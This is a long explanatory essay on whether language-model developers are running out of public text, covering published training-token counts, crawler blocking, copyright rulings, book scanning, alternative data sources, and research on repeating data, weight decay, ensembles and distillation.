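Critics of language models use the same comparison for the opposite purpose. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised an argument he associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that a system with the true core of human learning would not need so much data, so developers are scaling up the wrong thing. Amodei called the difference "a genuine puzzle" but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He said trained models learn quickly from whatever material a user gives them.

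The human example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone will discover how to do it by 2028. Measured progress is a better guide. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, though the interval is wide, from 1.3 to 6.3. Nobody knows how much of this comes from using data better. If the gain were equivalent to compute-optimal training with 2.5 times as much computing, it would have the same effect as about 1.6 (√2.5) times as much text each year. That would replace a good part, but not all, of the 2.4-fold yearly growth in text.

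### What a higher price could buy

Economists would expect a shortage to raise the price of data, and the higher price to increase the supply. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that leading laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. The extra money would pay for new sources of data and for research into using data better, and Epoch AI expected these efforts to succeed.

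Sutskever's comparison with fossil fuel also supports this side. American oil production peaked in 1970, as the geologist M. King Hubbert had predicted, but it passed that peak in 2018, after higher prices and better drilling made shale oil profitable.

Ordinary prose is harder to buy in bulk, and AI developers couldn't buy enough of it to replace the web. If writers charged five cents a word, a trillion tokens, or about 800 billion words, would cost $40 billion. Doubling a training set of 15 trillion tokens would therefore cost $600 billion, not much less than the four largest hyperscalers plan to invest in total this year. It would also take 24 million people a year, each writing 2,000 words every working day.

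AI developers can buy smaller amounts of much more valuable material, such as hard problems with worked solutions by specialists. Labelbox, one of the sponsors of Amodei's 2026 interview, already sells training tasks and advertises its network of subject experts. The price argument therefore depends on whether a small amount of expert work can replace a large amount of ordinary text.

### Sources other than text

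Another reply is that models can learn from data other than public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all the video on the web might be worth about a quadrillion tokens of text, similar to their upper estimate for the web's text. Private messages and closed social networks might hold another two quadrillion, though privacy law and rivalry between their owners would make most of this unavailable.

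Defenders of the data wall can fairly reply that a new source of fixed size only postpones the point when demand exceeds supply. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a source as large as the existing stock delays that point by less than ten months, and one nine times as large delays it by only 2.6 years.

Other sources of data could grow along with computing. Cameras are one, since the image sensors made in 2020 alone could record about a thousand times as much video in a year as the web holds, though most of it would be dull. Another is data that AI systems generate. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, Amodei gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that went from no ability at the board game Go to above human level by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

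Go, however, has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most writing lacks. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. If that remained true, models would keep improving in those fields while a shortage of text held them back elsewhere.

### Amodei's odds

Villalobos and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt progress, which he gave in a July 2023 interview, Hard Fork's *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023). The following month, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said that on a naive view developers were "not that far from running out of data", but he guessed that "this will not be a blocker". He said there were many sources of data and many ways to generate it, but declined to give further details.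 In late 2024 he still thought running out was possible, though he would bet against it.

In July 2025 he told the Big Technology Podcast that the chance of models ceasing to improve within two years was "maybe 20 or 25%". The higher number covers a stall from any cause, including a shortage of computing power or something nobody understands, so it doesn't mean he had become more worried about data. Sixteen of those 24 months have passed without a stall. If the risk was spread evenly over the period, about 8 to 10% remains for the other eight months. By early 2026 he was saying pretraining was still producing gains.

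He runs a company that raises money on the expectation that models will keep improving, so his optimism is not independent evidence. But he also sees results that outsiders don't, and he didn't dismiss the problem in 2023, when his estimate was 10%.

### What would change each side's mind

People who expect a data wall should change their minds if developers stop adding human text and their models keep improving at the old rate for several years. The improvement would have to include work that can't be scored automatically, such as legal advice or history, because both sides agree that models can practise mathematics without new human text. They should also change their minds if learning efficiency rises steadily, and by enough to replace the yearly growth in text.

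Their opponents should change their minds if a leading developer has much more computing power, offers high prices for data and still gets only the small gains that the formula predicts for larger models trained on the same text. It would also count against the economic argument if prices kept rising without adding much new material to the supply, or if substitutes worked well at first and then stopped helping.

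The size of training sets is, on its own, poor evidence of whether public text is running out. A developer might stop adding text because none is left, or because the money is better spent elsewhere, for instance on reinforcement learning. In the second case, training sets might never reach the size of the stock of public text, and a shortage of text would not be limiting the developer.

A controlled comparison would be more informative. By the refitted formula, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens of good text should have a loss about 0.007 lower than a model of the same size trained on 15 trillion. A developer could train one model on 15 trillion tokens of good text and another of the same size on that text plus 15 trillion tokens of a substitute, then compare their losses on human writing that neither has seen. If the substitute lowered the loss by about 0.007, it would be as good as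 new human text for that purpose. If it lowered the loss by only a tenth as much, the developer would still be short of text.

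## How much text models use now, and what can still be obtained

If training sets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would have reached about 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. The largest published counts matched that trend in 2025 but have since fallen far below it.

### Published token counts

The counts in the table cover pretraining and any further training on text before *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Alibaba and Meta announced the figures for Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout when they released the models. Most of the others come from the developers' technical reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The figures for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 come second-hand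 from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

| Released or reported | Model | Developer | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta | 15 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | Meta | About 40 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | 36 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 15.5 |
| 2025 | SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 11.2 |
| 2025 | Olmo 3 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 6.1 |
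| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 28.5 |
| April 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 25 |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 33 |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 20 |
| August 2026 | Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 12.5 |
| August 2026 | A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 8.2 |

These totals are only roughly comparable. Motif's tokenizer fits more text into each token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be over 15 trillion by other developers' tokenizers. A document that a model processes twice counts twice. Llama 4 Scout's total includes images, and some of the web text in Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data came from other models. Each total is therefore probably larger than the amount of distinct human writing it includes.

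DeepSeek's count of 33 trillion tokens, the highest in the table for 2026, is less than 40% of what the trend implied. Growth from 15 to 33 trillion in about two years is a factor of roughly 1.5 a year. If that continued, the largest published training runs would reach 400 trillion tokens, the level at which the supply was projected to run out, in about 2032 instead of 2028.

The projection concerned the largest models, however, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for theirs. Villalobos and colleagues had to infer GPT-4's count by applying the 20-token rule to an outside estimate of the computing used to train it. The estimate was 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which gave about 13 trillion tokens. By the same rule, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing would need 130 trillion. The leading closed models could still be on the trend, but nobody outside those companies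 can check.

### Why the published counts stopped growing

The main reason is probably that the companies that publish counts don't have much more computing than Meta used in 2024. Most of the large models in the table are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula C = 6ND counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion at a time, so training it took about 6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, only 1.5 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed. GLM-5 took about 1.1 times as many as Llama 3, and Kimi K2 took less than half as many. Under the 20-token rule, a 2.4-fold yearly increase in data goes with a nearly sixfold yearly increase in computing, and these developers' computing grew far less than that.

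Some models reached 30 trillion tokens by overtraining. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per active parameter. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that Meta tested ordinary models at 550 tokens per parameter when choosing a design for a model that runs on a home computer. At that ratio, the 30-billion-parameter model it chose would need about 16 trillion tokens.

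Training a model of fixed size on 86 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion would cost 2.6 times as much and, by the refitted scaling law, lower its loss by only about 0.007. The formula may not hold exactly for mixture-of-experts models, but a developer could reasonably decide to spend the money on something else.

Some companies did spend more on later stages of training. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, and improves it with reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model to imitate all the specialists. Nvidia did much the same with more than ten specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Neither company's report gives these stages' share of the total cost, so the size of the shift is unknown.

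Better selection of data may also have reduced the need for more text. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek removed mass-produced and template-based pages from its web data. Moonshot claims that its newer model, Kimi K3, turns computing into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous generation. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* lists "data recipes" among the causes of the gain, along with changes to the model's design and training, but doesn't separate their effects.

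A shortage could still be part of the explanation. Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, a post by a non-profit that builds networks for sharing private data, reports that more than 60% of the language models published from 2019 to 2023 relied on Common Crawl. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the archive holds about 130 trillion tokens. If developers can use 10 to 40% of that, as they assume for the web in general, they would have 13 to 52 trillion tokens without repeating any text. The largest published token counts fall in that range. A company that wanted much more would have to crawl the web itself or go back to pages it had rejected. Zhipu went back to rejected pages for GLM-5, training a classifier to find useful facts in pages of middling to low quality.

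But two of the reports show that a low token count doesn't necessarily mean a developer ran out of data. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens, then added new data but trained the larger Ultra on only 20 trillion. SK Telecom planned a first stage of about 8 trillion tokens for A.X K2 but stopped at 6.4 trillion.

A limit on training time may soon slow the growth in training data too. Epoch AI finds that training times for leading models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Leading models should reach that limit around 2027. If training times then stopped growing and nothing made up for the lost growth in computing, the 20-token rule implies that training data would grow about 2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Developers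 could avoid this slowdown by using more chips at once.

### Websites that shut out crawlers

While developers look for more text, many websites are trying to keep them away. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training sets. They tracked how restrictions changed over time in the sites' terms of service and in robots.txt, a file in which a site asks crawlers to avoid some or all of its pages.

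In a single year, from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt files put about 5% of the tokens in the C4 training dataset completely off limits. The share was 28% among C4's most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

If the stock of public text shrank by 5%, demand growing 2.4-fold a year would overtake it only three weeks sooner. A 45% loss would bring the date forward by eight months. The restrictions reduce the quality of the available text more than the quantity, because the sites that object most are often news organisations and others that pay people to write.

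Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file, so publishers have turned to stronger measures. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. OpenMined explains that publishers want to block crawlers because chatbots answer questions with material from their sites, often without a link, and so take away the visitors who brought in advertising money. Crawlers have also knocked some sites offline by overloading them. The blocks are often crude, and also shut out archives and academic researchers.

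Blocking a crawler mostly keeps developers from getting new writing, since they keep the copies they already have. The supply of new writing grows slowly anyway. For example, Nvidia's latest collection of code from GitHub, the main site for sharing programs, added 173 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### Copyright and scanned books

Courts could reduce the supply much more than website owners can, because nearly all recent writing is under copyright. In June 2025 the American federal judge William Alsup ruled on a case that authors brought against Anthropic. He found that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, and that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books and scan them for this purpose. But he also found that it had infringed copyright by downloading some seven million books from pirate libraries.

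Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in the United States, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. That is about $3,000 for each of the roughly 500,000 books covered. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that more than 91% of the eligible authors and publishers had claimed their shares.

The law is unsettled. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court decided a similar case in Meta's favour, but said that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. In July 2026 the publishers Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google. They say publishers let Google use their books for limited purposes such as its book search, but never agreed to let it train Gemini on them. If higher courts required permission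 to train on any copyrighted text, American developers could lose most of their supply at once.

For now, Alsup's ruling has made printed books attractive to AI companies. Anthropic began buying them in early 2024 under the name Project Panama, and within about a year it had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of copies. Workers cut off the spines, ran the pages through fast scanners and sent the remains for recycling. Other AI companies now buy through ISBNdb, a book-database firm that takes orders for 1,000 to a million volumes and keeps its customers' names secret. TMTPost, citing 404 Media, reports that one bookseller who used to sell about 20 books a week now sells hundreds. The buyers don't mind what the books are about and hardly look at the price, but they particularly want books printed before 2022, which cannot contain text from a chatbot.

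Assuming an average of 80,000 words, or 100,000 tokens, per book, a million books contain 100 billion tokens. ISBNdb's catalogue lists more than 111 million books. If a company could find and scan every one, it would have about 11 trillion tokens, a third of what DeepSeek used for one model, and less after removing different editions of the same work. Buying used books is still much cheaper than commissioning new prose. At ten dollars a copy, a trillion tokens would cost $100 million, excluding scanning, compared with $40 billion for the same amount of newly commissioned prose.

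The low price of used books also weakens the bargaining position of publishers who hope to sell licences. Oli Huggins of Packt, a publisher of technical books, told reporters that AI companies offer only about ten dollars a book for permanent training rights, which he called economically unattractive. A company that can legally buy and scan a used copy for a similar sum has little reason to offer more. Owners of material that can't be bought second-hand are better placed to sell licences. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. DeepSeek says it trains on licensed data as well as public web pages, though it does not name the licensors in its technical report.

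### Images, video and private text

Much larger reserves exist outside the public text of the web. The table uses Villalobos and colleagues' estimates. The last column shows how long each source would postpone the point when demand reaches the available stock, if developers could add all of the source's tokens to a stock of 400 trillion and demand grew 2.4-fold a year.

| Source | Estimated size (trillions of tokens) | Longest delay |
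|---|---|---|
| Images on the web | 300 | 8 months |
| Video on the web | 1,350 | 1.7 years |
| Closed platforms, such as Facebook | About 1,000 | 1.4 years |
| Messaging apps, such as WhatsApp | About 1,000 | 1.4 years |

All four together would delay the crossing by about 2.6 years, and the real delay would be much shorter.

The token count for images and video depends heavily on how a model divides up a picture. Meta's Muse Glimmer turns a picture 448 pixels square into 256 tokens, and a larger one into as many as 4,096. The extra tokens may only describe the same wall or sky in more detail, and successive frames of a video are nearly identical. A model can learn from pictures what a hinge looks like and how a door moves, but little about contract law. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which training on an even mix of text and another kind of data helped with both, but nobody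 has shown that a trillion tokens of video can replace a trillion tokens of text.

The speech in videos is closer to what a language model needs, but it yields little text. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech contain nine billion words, or about 11 billion tokens. That is less than a thousandth of Llama 3's training set.

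Privacy law and rivalry between owners prevent any one developer from using most private text. Villalobos and colleagues also expect social media posts to be worse than ordinary web pages. Even so, they calculate that the two private sources together would delay a shortage by about a year and a half.

Chatbot companies have one private source of text, their users' prompts. By mid-2025 ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to OpenMined. If the average prompt were 50 tokens long, that would be about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than any count in the first table. But many users ask for the same things, and long prompts often contain text pasted from elsewhere. Users' corrections are probably the most useful part, because they show developers where a model failed, but they are a small fraction of the total.

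OpenMined estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of the world's data, leaving more than 180 zettabytes unused. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so this is over 22 terabytes for every person alive, which is more than anyone has written. Most of it must be video, machine logs and copies of other files, so the figure is a very poor guide to how much text is left.

The organisation is more convincing when it argues that the data for specialised work is mostly inside companies and hospitals. For example, a system that helps doctors would benefit from medical records, which are split among hospitals, insurers and patients. Companies have begun connecting such records to AI models, but usually the software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with a question. This makes the model more useful for that company's work without adding the files to the training data for the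 next model.

### Specialists paid to write

Paying people to write makes more sense in post-training, which uses far less text. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion distinct tokens in that stage, about 0.3% of the 11.2 trillion they used before it. They assembled this set from existing collections, some of them synthetic. Commissioning all of it at five cents a word would have cost $1.5 billion. A large company could afford to commission 1% of it, which would have cost $15 million at that rate, or $300 million if specialists charged a dollar a word. Meta also used a mixture of human and synthetic examples to teach Muse Glimmer to follow instructions.

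Such examples can show a model how an accountant checks a set of books or a chemist plans an experiment, processes that people rarely describe in full on the web. They cannot supply the broad knowledge that a model gets from trillions of tokens.

### Short of text in one language

Text is scarce in some languages, such as Luxembourgish, even though the world total is several hundred trillion tokens. *ltzGLUE* (2026) presents a set of language tests and two small models trained in Luxembourgish. The training set had to be pieced together from news articles, readers' comments, transcripts of radio interviews and podcasts, parliamentary debates, chat rooms, Wikipedia and the example sentences in a dictionary. The web text consisted of one million sentences. At 20 words each, that is about 25 million tokens, or 1/600,000 of Llama 3's training set.

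If a thorough search found a hundred times as much text, the resulting 2.5 billion tokens would be enough, by the 20-token rule, for a model of 125 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth the size of Chinchilla. Buying more chips would not raise this limit, though a model can get much of its information about the world from text in German, French or English.

A small training set can reflect a limited budget rather than a shortage of text, even in a language that developers have neglected. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model built mainly for Tamil and trained on just 50 billion tokens. Its makers had a total budget of $5,000, and about $3,900 of computing would pay for only that many tokens.

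## How far repeating the same text can go

A developer who cannot get more text can train on the same text again. When Villalobos and colleagues projected that public text would last until about 2028, they assumed that repetition multiplies the usable stock by two to five.

By the second pass over a text, a model already predicts much of it well, so its errors are smaller and it learns less from correcting them. After many passes, the remaining errors mostly concern details that don't help predict any other text, such as a misprint or somebody's phone number, and the model can reduce them only by memorising. It then starts *overfitting*, which means that its predictions of the training text keep improving while its loss on unseen text rises.

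### The value of repeated text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. In one set of experiments, they held compute fixed and varied the amount of distinct text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. By their formula, a single pass over the 44 billion would have left the loss nearly 5% higher, so repetition gave about nine-tenths of the reduction in loss that fresh text would have. Scores on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly up to about four passes.

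They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the passes gives, to a close approximation:

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs. D' is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. R* controls how fast repeated text loses its value. The fitted R* was 15.4, so each pass is worth about 94% of the previous one.

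For 100 billion unique tokens and four epochs, R is 3:

D' = 100 + 100 × 15.4 × (1 − exp(−3/15.4)) ≈ 373 billion

With four epochs on 100 billion unique tokens, the developer processes 400 billion tokens and gets the benefit of 373 billion. With 40 epochs, R (the number of repeats after the first pass) is 39 and D' (the equivalent amount of unique data) is about 1,520 billion, but the developer processes 4,000 billion. Further passes are nearly worthless, because D' can never exceed 100 × (1 + 15.4) = 1,640 billion. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, sum up the older findings as almost no harm up to four epochs, useful gains up to about 16 and none after 40. By this formula, a fivefold gain takes fewer than six epochs, so the assumption behind the 2028 date looks modest.

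Muennighoff and colleagues also found that they could replace up to half of the ordinary text with Python code without lowering scores on language tasks. They expected that doubling a dataset with code and then training on it for four epochs would be as good as having eight times as much unique data.

### The missing cost of repetition

In this formula, extra passes can stop lowering the loss but can never raise it. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that too many passes could raise the loss, and before fitting the formula they removed most of the runs in which this happened.

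Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm back in. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. Their law counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, then adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version the penalty is:

P·R·N/U

N is the number of parameters, and the fitted value of P is about 0.023. A model with 1 billion parameters trained for four passes over 20 billion tokens has a penalty of only 0.023 × 3 × 1/20 ≈ 0.0035. With 1 billion tokens instead, the penalty is 0.07. Doubling the model size also doubles the penalty, since a larger model can memorise more. This version explained 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for the older formula.

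Lovelace and colleagues also refitted the older formula. They got an R* of about 7.8 on their own runs and 38.7 on the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, with fewer of the bad results removed. The table shows what each value implies for 100 billion unique tokens.

| Epochs | Effective tokens (billions), R* = 7.8 | R* = 15.4 | R* = 38.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 349 | 373 | 389 |
| 16 | 766 | 1,059 | 1,344 |
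| 40 | 875 | 1,518 | 2,557 |
| Unlimited | 880 | 1,640 | 3,970 |

The result for four epochs hardly depends on R*, but at 40 epochs the highest estimate is almost three times the lowest.

The penalty also changes how a developer should spend extra computing. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommended the opposite. Lovelace and colleagues tested both laws by training the model each predicted would be best. With 500 million unique tokens and the largest budget they tried, the older formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and that model reached a perplexity of 19.3. Their own law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and that model reached a better perplexity of 17.7. They traced the disagreement to the older study's scaling constants, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments and fitted the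 study's own runs poorly. With constants refitted to those runs, the older formula also gave larger models.

### Why larger models may need fewer epochs

Some researchers have reported that larger models tolerate less repetition, while others have reported that size makes little difference. Chai and Xiong (2026) explain most of the disagreement in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, and for each size they also measured how the loss fell as they added fresh text. This let them work out how much a repeated token was worth without relying on a fitted law.

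A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. After that, the value depended on how many tokens the model processed per parameter. Over eight epochs, the average value of a repeated token was zero or negative when the model processed only five tokens per parameter in total, but about 0.65 of a fresh token when it processed 300.

Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in models trained on 300. If each repeated pass counts for half, five epochs are worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times the unique text, compared with 4.5 times under the older formula with R* at 15.4. Ten epochs are worth 5.5 times the unique text, compared with 7.8 under the older formula. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass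 over the same text, which cannot happen under the older formula.

The extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on R·N/U, the quantity in the penalty above. When a developer hits a data wall, its text stays fixed while its models grow, so N/U rises and repetition adds more loss. In a separate set of runs on a fixed amount of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If unique text grows in proportion to the model, N/U stays the same and the best number of epochs hardly changes.

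Small trial runs can be misleading about how many times to repeat text. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) repeated a collection of mathematical text that made up 80% of the training mix. A 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 repetitions than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 repetitions gave a lower loss than 16 in all twelve paired runs, by about 0.5, and needed half as much training.

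Chai and Xiong found that repeating one portion of the data several times before moving on to the next did much more harm than spreading the repeats over the whole training run.

### Weight decay, ensembles and distillation

Developers can also change the training method so that the model memorises less. The simplest way is *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. Training keeps restoring the parameters that encode patterns found throughout the text, while the traces of a one-off detail tend to fade.

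The usual setting is 0.1. Raising it to 1.0 cut Lovelace and colleagues' overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. The stronger setting raised the loss of models that saw every token only once, but it helped when computing was plentiful and text was scarce. With 250 million unique tokens and the largest compute budget tested at that size, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text. They first tuned the ordinary method's model size, learning rate and number of epochs, and got a loss of about 3.75. They then tuned weight decay as well. The best weight decay for their larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With it, the loss kept falling as the models grew,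 towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

*Ensembling* lowered the loss further. It means training several models separately on the same text, each from a different random start and with the text in a different order, then averaging their outputs to predict each token. One explanation for the improvement is that each model picks up different regularities in the text, and the average draws on all of them. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17.

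They convert these losses into a gain in data efficiency by estimating how much text the ordinary method would need to do as well. It would need 5.17 times as much to match the unlimited ensemble, though this figure is extrapolated from one set of fitted curves to another. The best ensemble they actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and gained 3.75-fold. A single model of that size with strong weight decay gained 2.09-fold.

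Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every model in it must process every request. *Distillation* reduces the compute needed by training one small model, the student, to imitate a larger model or a group of models. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters each generate text, then trained a student of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and needed an eighth of the compute to run. A student also surpassed its teacher when the teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model of the same size. Kim and colleagues think the student avoided model collapse because they kept the original text in the mix.

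The improvement in prediction carried over to tests of knowledge and simple reasoning, where the best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by 9% on average. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on only 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly more than the 39.2% of a model trained on 73 billion. They call this a 17.5-fold gain. But the model with more text used the original settings, and just reducing the batch size, the amount of text processed between adjustments, improved the small-data result by nearly four points. The comparison therefore mixes better use of text with better tuning. Their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR does not include the 17.5-fold figure.

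Diffusion language models may also resist overfitting. An ordinary model always predicts the next token from the ones before it, so its task is the same on every pass over a text, whereas a typical diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, so its task changes with each pass. Lovelace and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ni and colleagues, *Diffusion language models are super data learners*, as showing that how much repetition a model can tolerate depends on what it is trained to predict. A fair comparison would need to give the ordinary model strong weight decay too, because otherwise some of the diffusion model's apparent advantage may only reflect the ordinary model's poor settings.

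### Documents that say the same thing

Training text can be repetitive even when a developer uses each document only once. The web has thousands of accounts of photosynthesis, and software that removes copies will keep them all if their wording differs. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model learns the same thing from such documents.

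Researchers took 1,000 documents and made altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For each version they calculated the *gradient*, the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. In small models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, the two gradients were much more alike. As models get better at capturing meaning, training on a translation becomes more like repeating the original.

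Larger training sets also have more of these overlaps. Kazdan and colleagues took about 190 million educational web pages and measured how similar in meaning each page was to its closest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million pages, this similarity rose at a steady, predictable rate as the sample grew. Beyond ten million pages, it rose much faster. In a collection of synthetic text, the same acceleration began at about a tenth of the size.

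They describe the combined effect with this formula:

effective documents = n / (1 + ρ·(n − 1)/K)

In this formula, n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is how similarly the model responds to two versions of the same meaning, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose 300 million documents express 100 million meanings. They are equivalent to 231 million independent documents if ρ is 0.1, but only 88 million if ρ is 0.8. These values of ρ are illustrative, but they show how the effective size of the same collection can shrink as the model improves.

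Kazdan and colleagues trained models on documents drawn at random from limited pools, so some documents were repeated. The smallest models performed as well as if the pool were unlimited, but larger ones fell increasingly short of that. A developer who extrapolated from the small models would therefore overestimate how much useful text was left. However, the largest model had only 344 million parameters, too few to recognise two differently worded texts as equivalent, so the test used exact copies. Kazdan and colleagues call this a worst case. Unlike an exact copy, a French translation of an English page also teaches some French.

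### When only some of the text is scarce

Developers often need to repeat only the part of their text that is in short supply. Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of plentiful general text and a small amount of specialised text, such as German, Swahili or mathematics. The models could train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times before more repetition stopped helping, because the rest of the mixture was still new to them. For Luxembourgish, which has about 25 million tokens of web text, 20 repetitions would provide 500 million tokens of training text. The best number of repetitions was lower for larger models, but they still reached a lower loss than smaller ones.

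Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating the best text with accepting slightly worse text. They ranked web pages by quality and used top shares of different sizes as the scarce part of a mixture. After 30 billion tokens of training, the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33 and the top 1% gave 2.80, because the smaller set had to be repeated many more times. A developer short of excellent text may do better to lower the standard a little than to repeat the same text dozens of times.

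Repetition works differently in post-training. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to problems. With the same number of training steps, 128 passes over 400 solutions beat one pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points on hard mathematics and science tests. Part of the gain came from completing more answers within the length limit. Models completed 89% of their answers after 32 passes over a smaller set, compared with 24% after one pass. At this stage a model mainly needs to learn how to set out and complete an argument, and a few hundred examples seem to be enough.

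### How much time this buys

Suppose that better training methods make a fixed stock of text go four or five times as far. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, the extra time is:

ln 4 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.6 years, or ln 5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.8 years

The projected crossing would move from 2028 to about the end of 2029. Kim and colleagues' baseline also made several passes over its text, so this gain would add to the one from ordinary repetition, which the projection already includes. If token counts grew more slowly, at the 1.5-fold yearly rate of the published counts, the same gain would last 3.4 to 4 years.

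The gain may not carry over to the largest models, though. Kim and colleagues tested their methods on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves suggest that the advantage would persist with more text, but they warn that the curves are noisy. Each model in their best ensemble had seven parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would require five models of 105 trillion parameters each. A developer would have to use a much smaller ensemble, and would probably get a smaller gain.

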